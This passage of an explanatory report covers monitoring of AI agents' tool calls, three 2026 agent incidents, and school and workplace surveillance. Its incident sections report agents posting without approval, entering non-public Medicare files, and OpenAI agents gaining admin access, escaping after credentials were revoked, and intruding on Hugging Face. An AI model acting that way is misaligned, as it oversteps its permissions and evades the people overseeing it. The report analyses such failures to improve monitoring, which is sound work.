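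The base rate in this example is an assumption, so the next table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

| Harmful calls | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Review time per real alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% | 28 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 1.9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 400 | 2% | 16 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.83 | 400 | 0.2% | 155 hours |

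The workload hardly changes across the last three rows because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. If an organisation's agents became ten times safer, its reviewers would find a tenth as many harmful calls, but it would need almost as many reviewers as before. At one harmful call in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall roughly fiftyfold, from 0.4% to about 0.008%, for half the alerts to be real.

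The reviewers' own mistakes come on top of the classifier's. If *m* is the classifier's false negative rate and *r* is the share of real alerts that reviewers recognise, the two together catch

(1 − *m*) · *r*

of all harmful calls. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, that would be 0.83 × 0.136, or about 11%, which is one of the ten harmful calls. Reviewers would probably do better than that, since an alert already tells them that something may be wrong. But an alert that is false 49 times out of 50 doesn't tell them much.

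Auto mode reduces this problem because a blocked call doesn't automatically go to a person. Claude usually either finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. Nobody has to review the block when Claude finds another way, but it can do so only for calls it can easily replace. At these rates, the student-services office gets fewer than fifty alerts a term, which is too few to cause the problem, but a university that ran hundreds of such agents would have it.

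Security teams have worked with queues like this for years. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, that they routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The burnout figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how many real alerts tired analysts miss or how much of the burnout comes from alerts rather than night shifts. Srikumar and Nguyen add that reviewing agents takes different knowledge. In their example of a bank taking on new clients, the reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, and experience with sorting alerts doesn't teach that. Similarly, whoever reviews the office's alerts needs to know what students and their friends expect it to keep private.

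### Sorting alerts and choosing a response

Triage means deciding which alerts people review first and which they may never review. Suppose staff have time for 100 of the 408 alerts. If they pick at random, they will see about two of the eight real ones. They can do better only if something about an alert, such as the tool or recipient involved, helps predict whether it is real or how much harm it could do.

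Severity levels set how quickly staff should respond to each alert in such a ranking. In the office, an attempt to email an outside address after opening a student's record could be at the top level, which calls a staff member immediately. A reply that mentions a third person could wait in a queue until someone is free. A single refused lookup could go into a weekly review.

These levels can miss a serious problem made up of minor events. According to SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the early signs of the July attack on Hugging Face each fell below the threshold for escalation. Triage therefore also has to combine related alerts. Five refused lookups for five different students within an hour should go to the top level, even though each one alone would wait until Friday. Combining alerts also shortens the queue, since twenty warnings about one faulty session need only one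 investigation.

Reviewers can also sample the calls that raised no alert. In the example, the classifier misses 1.7 harmful calls a day among about 99,600 that it doesn't flag. Somebody who read 1,000 of these at random every day would find a harmful one about every two months. Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare harm, though it can reveal common minor faults. Planted test cases measure the miss rate with much less reading, as long as they resemble real harmful calls. A second reviewer can also recheck a sample of the alerts that the first reviewer dismissed, to see whether dismissals have become automatic.

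When an alert looks serious, staff or the system can do three things:

- **Block the call.** The agent carries on with the rest of its task and may look for another way to the same result.
- **Pause the session.** Nothing more happens until a person decides. If the alert was false, the student waits for nothing.
- **Revoke access.** The agent loses its account or keys, which stops every session that uses them. In the office, all students would have to wait for staff to answer by hand.

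Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the share of alerts that are real. If that share is *p*, a pause on a real alert prevents harm *H*, and a pause on a false one costs *D* in delay, then pausing pays when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *D*.

With *p* at 2%, the harm has to be about 49 times as bad as the delay to justify a pause. Disclosing a confidence to the wrong person is probably that bad compared with an hour's delay, but perhaps not compared with a delay that makes a student miss a deadline. So the office should pause the agent only for actions it can't undo, and make sure somebody responds quickly. Revoking the agent's access makes sense when an unauthorized person may control its account, or when the agent keeps retrying blocked calls in new forms.

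### How long three failures lasted

Three cases from 2026 show where the time goes between an event and its discovery.

| Case | First event | First discovery | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal agent | March | Within about two hours | The same |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI: up to 54 days | 11 September: 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Two to five days later, by Hugging Face | The same; OpenAI made the link on 20 July, after 11 days |

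The Meta case was the shortest. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which treats the details as allegations, an internal agent posted wrong technical advice on a company forum without approval. An employee followed it, which exposed sensitive company and user data to colleagues who weren't authorised to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident, which set off a "Sev-1" alert, a high severity level. Srikumar and Nguyen say two hours passed before anyone caught the mistake, but the other two accounts say the whole exposure lasted two hours, so detection may have been faster. The agent didn't change any permissions itself, so a gate on its tool calls would have covered only the forum post and not the harmful step, which was the employee's decision to trust the advice.

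In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test when it got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The access happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff there opened the email nearly 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening.

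Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia had a warning to act on. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document the access and another 29 days to send a warning. It attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency's own systems never issued an alert, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. OpenAI could find the access only because it had kept records of its test runs for weeks after they ended.

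The "low" rating also shows how heavily a severity rating depends on what the scale measures. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and by that standard the rating was reasonable. But an AI agent had broken into a government system, which was serious whatever the files contained, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of it until 19 September. A scale for agents probably needs two scores, one for the harm done and one for how far the agent went beyond its instructions.

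In the Hugging Face case, the warnings came before the harm. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

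Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its published log, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, starts on 9 July, and accounts differ by a few days on when the attack was detected. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts, and says that the connection between several signals revealed the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a second-hand account, adds that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

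A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders, the next day, to connect its agents with the attack. That was 23 days after the alert that on-call staff had judged harmless. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which staff did not do after the June alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two outside research groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review doesn't cover the June decision.

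Under a new rule at OpenAI, responders called to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the run continued when they were in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody responds. The rule is practical only if few alerts reach the top level. It also needs someone on duty at all hours, and covering one post for 168 hours a week takes more than four full-time staff. A student-services office can't pay for that, but it could let the agent prepare drafts at the weekend and hold them until Monday.

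Reconstructing the attack afterwards was also too large a job for unaided people. Hugging Face's log of it contains about 17,600 actions, and one person reading an action a minute would need over seven working weeks. Language models did the analysis in hours. Commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. The office would have a similar reason to analyse its traces in-house, since sending them to an outside model would disclose the students' messages again.

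Outsiders also need a way to reach an office when they notice a problem before it does. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister conceded that staff checked the Medicare inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A warning to the student-services office would probably arrive in the shared mailbox, where the agent it was about would read it first. The office should publish a separate address for such reports, with an inbox that the agent can't open and a person reads every day.

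## How do schools monitor pupils, and how well does it work?

Many American schools use a similar system to monitor pupils. Software scans what pupils type, a company's reviewers check what it flags, and school staff receive the alerts that the reviewers pass on. These systems have covered millions of pupils for years, so a fair amount is known about what happens after an alert, but there is far less evidence on whether the alerts prevent harm.

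### Filters, screens and accounts

Web filters are the oldest layer of school monitoring. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, schools that take certain federal discounts on internet access must block obscene images and, for minors, other images considered harmful to them. They must also adopt a policy for monitoring minors' online activity, but the Act doesn't require them to track what any identifiable person does online.

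Filters also block ordinary schoolwork. KPBS (2025) describes a teacher who had to improvise a 90-minute class because the filter blocked the site she had planned to use. It also cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, in which about 70% of both teachers and pupils said that filters get in the way of assignments. The survey counts people who have noticed a problem, so it doesn't measure what share of pages the filters block wrongly.

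The next layer is software on the pupil's device, which can record searches and visited sites or let a teacher watch screens during a lesson. A Senate investigation found that over 7,000 schools or districts used products from GoGuardian, a large supplier, in 2021, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* by Bryan and Lurye (2025) of the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP).

Other services scan pupils' accounts. Gaggle can review emails, documents, links and calendar entries in a Google or Microsoft account, according to the AI Incident Database. About 1,500 districts, with some six million pupils, use it. Bark's school tool scans email, browsing and stored files, and alerts both schools and parents. According to Lightspeed Systems' product page *Suicide Prevention*, Lightspeed Alert works across all the sites a pupil visits. The categories overlap, since GoGuardian also sells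 alerts about self-harm. GoGuardian at first matched keywords, which produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, so it added machine learning in 2018, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018).

### One alert, from the scan to the police

Bryan and Lurye describe how Gaggle monitors pupils' school accounts. Its algorithm scans the accounts at all hours, whether pupils log in on a school laptop or their own. When it detects a possible sign of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. If a pupil writes in a document on her school account that she doesn't want to be alive, the first person to read it is therefore a stranger who works for the company. Gaggle calls its reviewers trained safety professionals, while pupils suing a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that the company uses outside contractors.

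If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones a school official. In the rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the pupil. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told the reporters that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

Police can also become involved in other ways. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an AP investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have needed urgent care, but an attorney told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

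State law can also limit a school's choice about how to respond to an alert. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. In August 2023, a 13-year-old there, whose friends had been teasing her about her complexion, replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the chat, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment. But because the rule covers "any threat", a reviewer who passes on an ambiguous sentence may set off a police response that school staff don't feel free to stop.

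### What pupils know and how they can object

Many families don't know about the monitoring. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2024) found that 88% of surveyed teachers said their school used software to monitor pupils' activity, but only 45% of parents knew that their child's school did. When Durham, North Carolina, tried out Gaggle in 2021, one teacher promised a pupil that an assignment on mental health would be confidential. Gaggle then alerted school officials to what the pupil had disclosed. A classmate told Bryan and Lurye that nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known about the trial.

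Families who do know about the monitoring often can't opt out. A father in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked whether his daughter could use her own laptop instead of the district's, and the district refused. Lawrence doesn't let pupils opt out either, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025).

Neither AP investigation describes a formal way to contest an alert. In Lawrence, the principal's office called in pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their work as nudity. The software had already deleted the images from their school accounts, so only pupils with copies on their own devices could show that it was wrong. Deletion protects other people if an image is illegal, but keeping a locked copy for an authorised person to inspect would have protected the pupils too.

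### What the alert counts can show

Lawrence is the best documented case because the AP obtained its alert data through a public records request. In ten months, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One former pupil said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

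About one alert in three was therefore worth pursuing. That is much better than the one in fifty calculated for a large organisation's agents, partly because distress among teenagers is far more common than harmful tool calls. But if Gaggle's reviewers had already discarded the flags they thought harmless, as the company says they do, the software's own flags must have been wrong more often than these alerts were. The district later changed its settings to reduce false alerts, so the figure may no longer apply.

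The count also leaves out whatever Gaggle missed, so it can't be used to calculate a false negative rate. The counsellor in Vancouver said pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them, so a pupil who sets off no alerts isn't necessarily safe.

Other districts' figures are hard to compare with these.

| District | Period | What was counted | What is known about the outcome |
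|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 alerts | Almost two-thirds were non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils with an alert, about 10% of enrolment | Many serious, many false; no overall split |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, including 281 for suicide | No outcomes reported |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts received by the safety programme | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

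Vancouver had alerts about roughly 100 in every 1,000 pupils in a year, while Polk's safety programme received little more than one alert per 1,000 pupils a year. The safety programme probably saw only the most serious alerts, or the districts chose different settings, since children in Washington are surely not eighty times as troubled as children in Florida. We can therefore learn little about the pupils or the product from the number of alerts alone. Lurye notes that companies don't disclose their rates of false alerts, so the public learns them only where a school keeps its own count.

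### The case for monitoring

School staff do report cases in which an alert led them to a pupil in time. Lawrence officials say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Vancouver, alerts often led counsellors to pupils whose struggles might otherwise have gone unnoticed. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle-school pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that staff would read the request.

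The research organisation RAND heard similar accounts in interviews for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). According to CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*, a summary for school boards, school staff and health care providers described a pupil at imminent risk of suicide whom other prevention programmes would probably have missed. These accounts deserve weight whatever the tools' average error rate, because a counsellor who finds a pupil planning suicide has learned something urgent.

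They can't show how many deaths the software prevents, though. Without the alert, a friend might have spoken up or the crisis might have passed. Staff also remember a useful alert more readily than a pupil who stopped writing things down. RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no study that had comprehensively examined the effect on suicide prevention.

A district also can't tell from its own figures whether monitoring prevents suicides. Suppose 10 in 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year, roughly the US rate for older teenagers, and monitoring prevents a quarter of those deaths. Vancouver, with about 22,000 pupils, would expect two deaths a year without monitoring and one or two with it. Ordinary year-to-year variation would hide that difference.

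A comparison group would have to be very large. If *n* is the expected number of deaths in the unmonitored group, an equally large monitored group would have 0.75*n*. The expected difference is 0.25*n*, and chance variation in that difference has a standard deviation of about √(1.75*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

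0.25*n* = 2.8 × √(1.75*n*), so *n* ≈ 220.

At 10 deaths per 100,000 pupils, that means about 2.2 million pupils in each group for a year, and more if the districts differ in other ways. A study of this size may be feasible, because Gaggle alone covers about six million pupils. If districts that were about to buy such software started using it on randomly chosen dates, researchers could compare those already using it with those still waiting.

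The same assumption makes one company claim look doubtful. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that Gaggle claims in its marketing to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, by measures the company designed itself. Six million pupils would have about 600 suicides a year, or 3,000 in five years, so Gaggle would have had to prevent nearly twice as many deaths as would normally occur among all of them. Some of the claimed cases may have involved violence rather than suicide, but the figure probably counts serious alerts as lives saved.

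Hospital visits are more common than deaths and so easier to study, but monitoring can increase them, as it did in Polk County. Some researchers use the software's own output instead. Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used data from Bark, which employed several of the researchers, to compare 227 young people. They linked severe alerts about suicide or self-harm to earlier signs of risk online, such as cyberbullying. Because the outcome was one of Bark's alerts, the study can't show whether the alerts were right or whether they helped anyone.

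Money spent on software also can't be spent on other help. Vancouver's contract costs $328,036 for three school years, about as much as one extra counsellor. One of RAND's researchers points out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors to respond. A fair trial would therefore compare the software with an extra counsellor as well as with doing nothing.

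### Privacy, home use and LGBTQ pupils

Monitoring can do harm even when an alert is accurate. When the Vancouver district released records to the reporters, it accidentally included almost 3,500 sensitive documents. The files contained pupils' names, and anybody with a link could open them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login to view screenshots after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly from their phones at night. A short-lived login code might serve the same purpose with less risk.

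In those files, at least six pupils were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender. LGBTQ pupils have higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts than their peers and often look for support online, so their searches for help are likely to trigger alerts. In Durham, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

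Surveys suggest that such problems aren't confined to a few districts. According to Education Week (2023), LGBTQ pupils reported more discipline as a result of monitoring than other pupils did, and special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of a pupil whom police had contacted after an alert. The latest survey, for the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand*, questioned 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 high-school pupils about the 2024–25 school year. *Hand in hand* concludes that monitoring remains ubiquitous and continues to harm pupils. The samples are nationally representative, but the answers are self-reported. Pupils may not know that software prompted a meeting with the principal, and a teacher's knowledge of one arrest doesn't show how common arrests are.

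Monitoring at home falls most heavily on pupils who have no computer of their own. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) describes a 2021 survey in which 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on pupils' personal ones. A wealthier pupil can search for something private on another machine. The Owasso father's daughter stopped looking up anything personal on her school device, including questions about her period. This protected her privacy, but she also lost a way to get information, a harm that would not be counted as a false positive.

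Conversations with AI tools can end up in the same alerts. The documents released in Vancouver included excerpts from pupils' role-play with chatbots. A chatbot may invite a pupil to write as a violent or suicidal character, and a scanner then picks up alarming text that is very little evidence of what the pupil means. But some pupils may tell a chatbot about a crisis they wouldn't mention to a counsellor, so ignoring these conversations could mean missing pupils who need help.

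### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district on 1 August 2025. They allege that it has scanned all pupils' school accounts round the clock since November 2023 without suspecting anyone in particular, according to the high school's student newspaper, The Budget (2025). Their claims rest on the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which restricts searches by public bodies. Some of the pupils are journalists. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from Gaggle to protect their confidential material, but the pupils say the district never honoured that agreement.

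The district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. It then argued that the court should dismiss the case because it no longer used Gaggle. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument, finding that the challenged conduct was otherwise unchanged. She dismissed the school board and two administrators as defendants but let the constitutional claims against the district continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*.

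She also dismissed some claims by pupils who had already graduated. These were requests for an order to stop the monitoring or declare it unlawful, and graduates are no longer subject to it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. A pupil who sues in her final year may therefore lose the chance to change the policy before the case reaches trial. The parent of a pupil in Saint Paul, Minnesota, had less success suing another monitoring company, Securly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* dismissed her case for lack of standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury.

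The Lawrence pupils' clearest victory so far is about access to records. Student journalists had asked for the ManagedMethods contract and related messages, and the district delayed for months. In summer 2026, Vratil ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in the pupils' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The ruling doesn't decide whether the monitoring is constitutional. A jury trial is scheduled for 4 January 2027.

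The Lawrence school district says it continues to monitor pupils to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. Compliance is a good reason to keep a web filter and a monitoring policy, but a weaker reason to scan every pupil's documents, because the Act doesn't require schools to track identifiable users.

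### England's standards

England puts more emphasis on who is responsible. Since 2023 the Department for Education has published filtering and monitoring standards for schools and colleges. Under these standards, each school should name the people responsible for both systems, led by the senior member of staff in charge of child protection. The school should review both systems at least once a year, and its filter should block harmful material without unreasonably affecting teaching.

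Under the standards, a school chooses how to monitor pupils based on the risks it has identified. Teachers can watch screens in the classroom, staff can check network logs, or the school can put software on each device. Not every school has to buy a service like Gaggle, and in a small primary school, a teacher in the room may be enough. The standards give parents a person to complain to and give the school a regular occasion to notice that its filter blocks too much. But they don't set an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a school could follow them and still not know how often its alerts are wrong.

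The department also sets expectations for AI products that pupils use. Since January 2025, these have included blocking harmful content and alerting a supervisor when a pupil tries to reach it or appears to disclose a risk to their safety. A chatbot that meets them would do the first part of Gaggle's job itself, but someone at the school would still have to read the alert and decide what to do.

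## How do employers monitor workers, and what does it do to them?

Like schools, employers scan accounts for worrying content, but many also track how fast people work, where they are and whether they are behaving unusually. They do this for security (protecting data and property), safety (preventing injuries) or performance (measuring work or speeding it up). The evidence differs by purpose, so we can learn little about a lorry driver's fatigue alarm from a result about call-centre targets.

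### What employers record

| Method | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Email and data-loss scanning | Messages, uploads and copied files that match a pattern or a known confidential document | Sending a student her own record looks like a leak |
| Activity and keystroke tracking | Programs in use, websites, mouse movements, keys pressed | Someone reading on paper looks idle |
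| Screenshots | Whatever is on the screen at set intervals | A private message may be open |
| Location tracking | The position of a phone, vehicle or badge | A driver stuck in traffic looks slow |
| Behavioural analytics | Departures from a person's or group's usual pattern | New duties look like a threat |

Some keystroke-tracking products only count key presses. Others store which keys a person pressed, so they capture passwords and sentences that the person deleted before sending.

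Estimates of how common workplace monitoring is vary widely. In a 2023 survey for the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, 19% of people believed that an employer had monitored them. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, managers at 90% of American firms reported using at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The British survey misses people who were monitored without knowing it, while the OECD's definition includes software that only assigns shifts, so the share of workers under close surveillance is probably between the two surveys' figures.

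Other popular numbers are weaker evidence. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 1,705% rise in online searches about monitoring people at home in April 2020, but people who search for monitoring tools don't necessarily buy them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, summarised 217 public comments in *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). Cameras were among the tools commenters mentioned most, but people who write to the government about surveillance aren't a representative sample.

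### How a system scores one unusual download

An insider threat is a risk from someone who already has legitimate access. Suppose Ruth, who approves the student-services agent's replies, downloads 400 student files one Thursday. The numbers below are invented, and commercial products use more signals, but a simple system could work like this:

1. **Collect.** The system gathers records from the file server, the mail server and Ruth's laptop, and links them to her account.
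2. **Build a baseline.** Over the past 60 working days, Ruth typically downloaded 20 files a day. The system uses logarithms because a few busy days would otherwise distort the average.
3. **Measure the departure.** If *x* is today's count, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of her past counts on the logarithmic scale, the departure is *z* = (log₁₀ *x* − *μ*)/*σ*. With *μ* = 1.3 and *σ* = 0.3, this gives (2.6 − 1.3)/0.3, or about 4.3.
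4. **Compare with colleagues.** People in similar jobs typically downloaded 40 files that day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the same scale. Against them, Ruth's departure is 2.5.
5. **Add context.** She copied the files to a USB stick that she had never used before, which adds 20 points.
6. **Combine and compare.** The system multiplies the first departure by 10 and the second by 6, then adds the points for the stick: 43 + 15 + 20 = 78. The threshold is 70, so an analyst gets an alert.

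The analyst phones Ruth's manager and learns that the records system will be down on Friday, when an exam board needs the files. If the whole office had prepared the same way, the comparison with colleagues would have added almost nothing to the score, which would have been 63.

If Ruth's daily totals followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a day like this would occur less than once in 100,000 working days. But deadlines make extreme days much more common than that, and most of them are innocent. A patient thief could also avoid standing out by taking the same 400 files at 25 a day for 16 days.

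As with the agent's alerts, nearly all of these would be false. If a university monitors 5,000 staff for 250 working days and flags 0.1% of each day's scores, it gets 1,250 alerts a year. If three of those are real thefts, an analyst would needlessly look into a colleague's behaviour more than 1,200 times.

The system also has to record everyone's normal behaviour for months to notice one abnormal day. A fixed rule requiring approval for more than 100 student files a day would have caught Ruth's download without any history. Behavioural analytics makes more sense where no such limit would fit the work, though it still wouldn't reveal why someone took the files.

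### Safety monitoring has the best case

GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) draws on 122 studies from 2020 to 2024 and interviews with 11 organisations. Of the 36 studies on physical health and safety, 13 found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it can increase it. The effect seems to depend largely on how employers use the data. A wristband that alerts a worker to rest when her heart rate is too high may protect her. If a delivery company uses tracking to set delivery times without allowing for traffic, drivers may take risks to meet them.

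The count of 13 to 4 is somewhat misleading, though, because most of the 13 papers are about building or testing sensors, and one is about designing an antenna for tracking tags. A sensor that detects fatigue accurately could prevent injuries, but only if the employer then lets people rest. GAO also cautions that many of the 122 studies rely on workers' self-reports, few use clinical measures, and some don't follow people over time.

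The findings on mental health are less encouraging. Two of 38 studies found that workers feel safer when employers monitor for safety, while eight found that constant surveillance harms them. A lone worker may be glad that somebody would notice an accident but resent an alarm about the length of her lunch break.

### Performance monitoring doesn't seem to improve performance

The largest review of this question is *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), which combines results from 94 independent samples with a total of 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it found higher stress among monitored workers, whatever the type of monitoring.

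*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 233 results from 70 samples. It reports correlations (*r*), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker scores higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, assuming the groups are the same size and their scores follow a bell curve.

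| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 56% |
| Performance | −0.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or slacking | 0.09 | 55% |

These effects are small, and monitoring doesn't make most people miserable. But on average it leaves workers slightly worse off, and its average effect on output is about zero. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other.

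Monitoring can also help in some jobs even if its average effect is zero. *The Invisible Eye?*, a paper in *Personnel Psychology*, reports a field study in which call quality was better when assessments were closer together. Calls are short, similar and fairly easy to grade, and frequent assessment gives supervisors more chances to correct mistakes. Student services work is less uniform and harder to grade, so an employee who spends an hour helping a bereaved student would look unproductive beside one who sends forty standard replies.

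Bad measures can hurt workers even where the average effect is small. Seven of the organisations GAO interviewed pointed to flawed benchmarks, which may be based on a group with too few older or disabled workers. One researcher gave the example of a hotel housekeeper who can't finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on site would hear the reason, but software records only an unfinished room. According to the GAO blog, some workers jiggle a mouse to meet arbitrary activity targets, so their employers pay for the software and get worse information.

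Monitoring software may also affect people differently from a human supervisor. Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared algorithmic with human surveillance in four experiments. In two of them, people had to come up with ideas, and those who believed an algorithm was assessing them criticised the surveillance more and performed worse. The tasks were brief, so it isn't clear whether the difference would last once employees got used to the system.

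### Can monitoring make people break rules?

In the first of two studies, Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees, some of whom worked under monitoring. The monitored employees were more likely to report things like stealing equipment, ignoring instructions and deliberately working slowly. The survey doesn't show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, because employers may install monitoring where rule-breaking is already a problem.

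The second study was an experiment with about 200 other employees. The researchers gave them tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The half who believed they were being watched cheated more. Since the researchers decided who got which message, existing misconduct can't explain the difference.

The proposed explanation is that monitoring reduces people's sense of agency. People who feel watched start to feel, without quite noticing it, that whoever is watching is responsible for their conduct, so they rely less on their own moral standards. This is plausible, but people who cheat in a short experiment don't risk losing their jobs, and the small correlation of 0.09 in Siegel's review suggests that the effect is modest across workplaces. "Rule-breaking" is also a broad term. Thiel told BRINK News that the deviance he studies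 ranges from sabotage and theft to arriving late.

There is also good evidence that monitoring can improve workers' conduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, and compared the changes at each one with those at restaurants that hadn't yet installed it. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because managers replaced them.

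Both findings could be right. The restaurant software looked for particular tricks with bills, so a waiter who used one was likely to get caught. General surveillance may weaken people's sense of responsibility without making any particular offence much harder. If so, an employer worried about stolen student files would do better to watch bulk downloads than everyone's keystrokes. But neither study tests the insider-threat systems described above, and none of the reviews measures how many data thefts such systems prevent.

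### What makes monitoring less harmful

Workers feel better about monitoring when they are told about it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), an early version of the Ravid review, found more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. But openness doesn't seem to remove the stress, which the final version found regardless of how employers monitored. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes an experiment in which the usual justifications did not improve people's view of a company that monitored heavily.

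**A narrow purpose** reduces how much data an employer needs and makes misuse easier to spot. The early Ravid analysis found no performance gain from monitoring without an explicit purpose. Seven of GAO's 11 organisations worried about employers using tools for unintended purposes, such as judging productivity with a system meant for security. In the student-services office, the approval log exists to show who released a reply. If a manager used Ruth's 21 seconds to rank her against colleagues, she would have a reason to approve drafts even faster.

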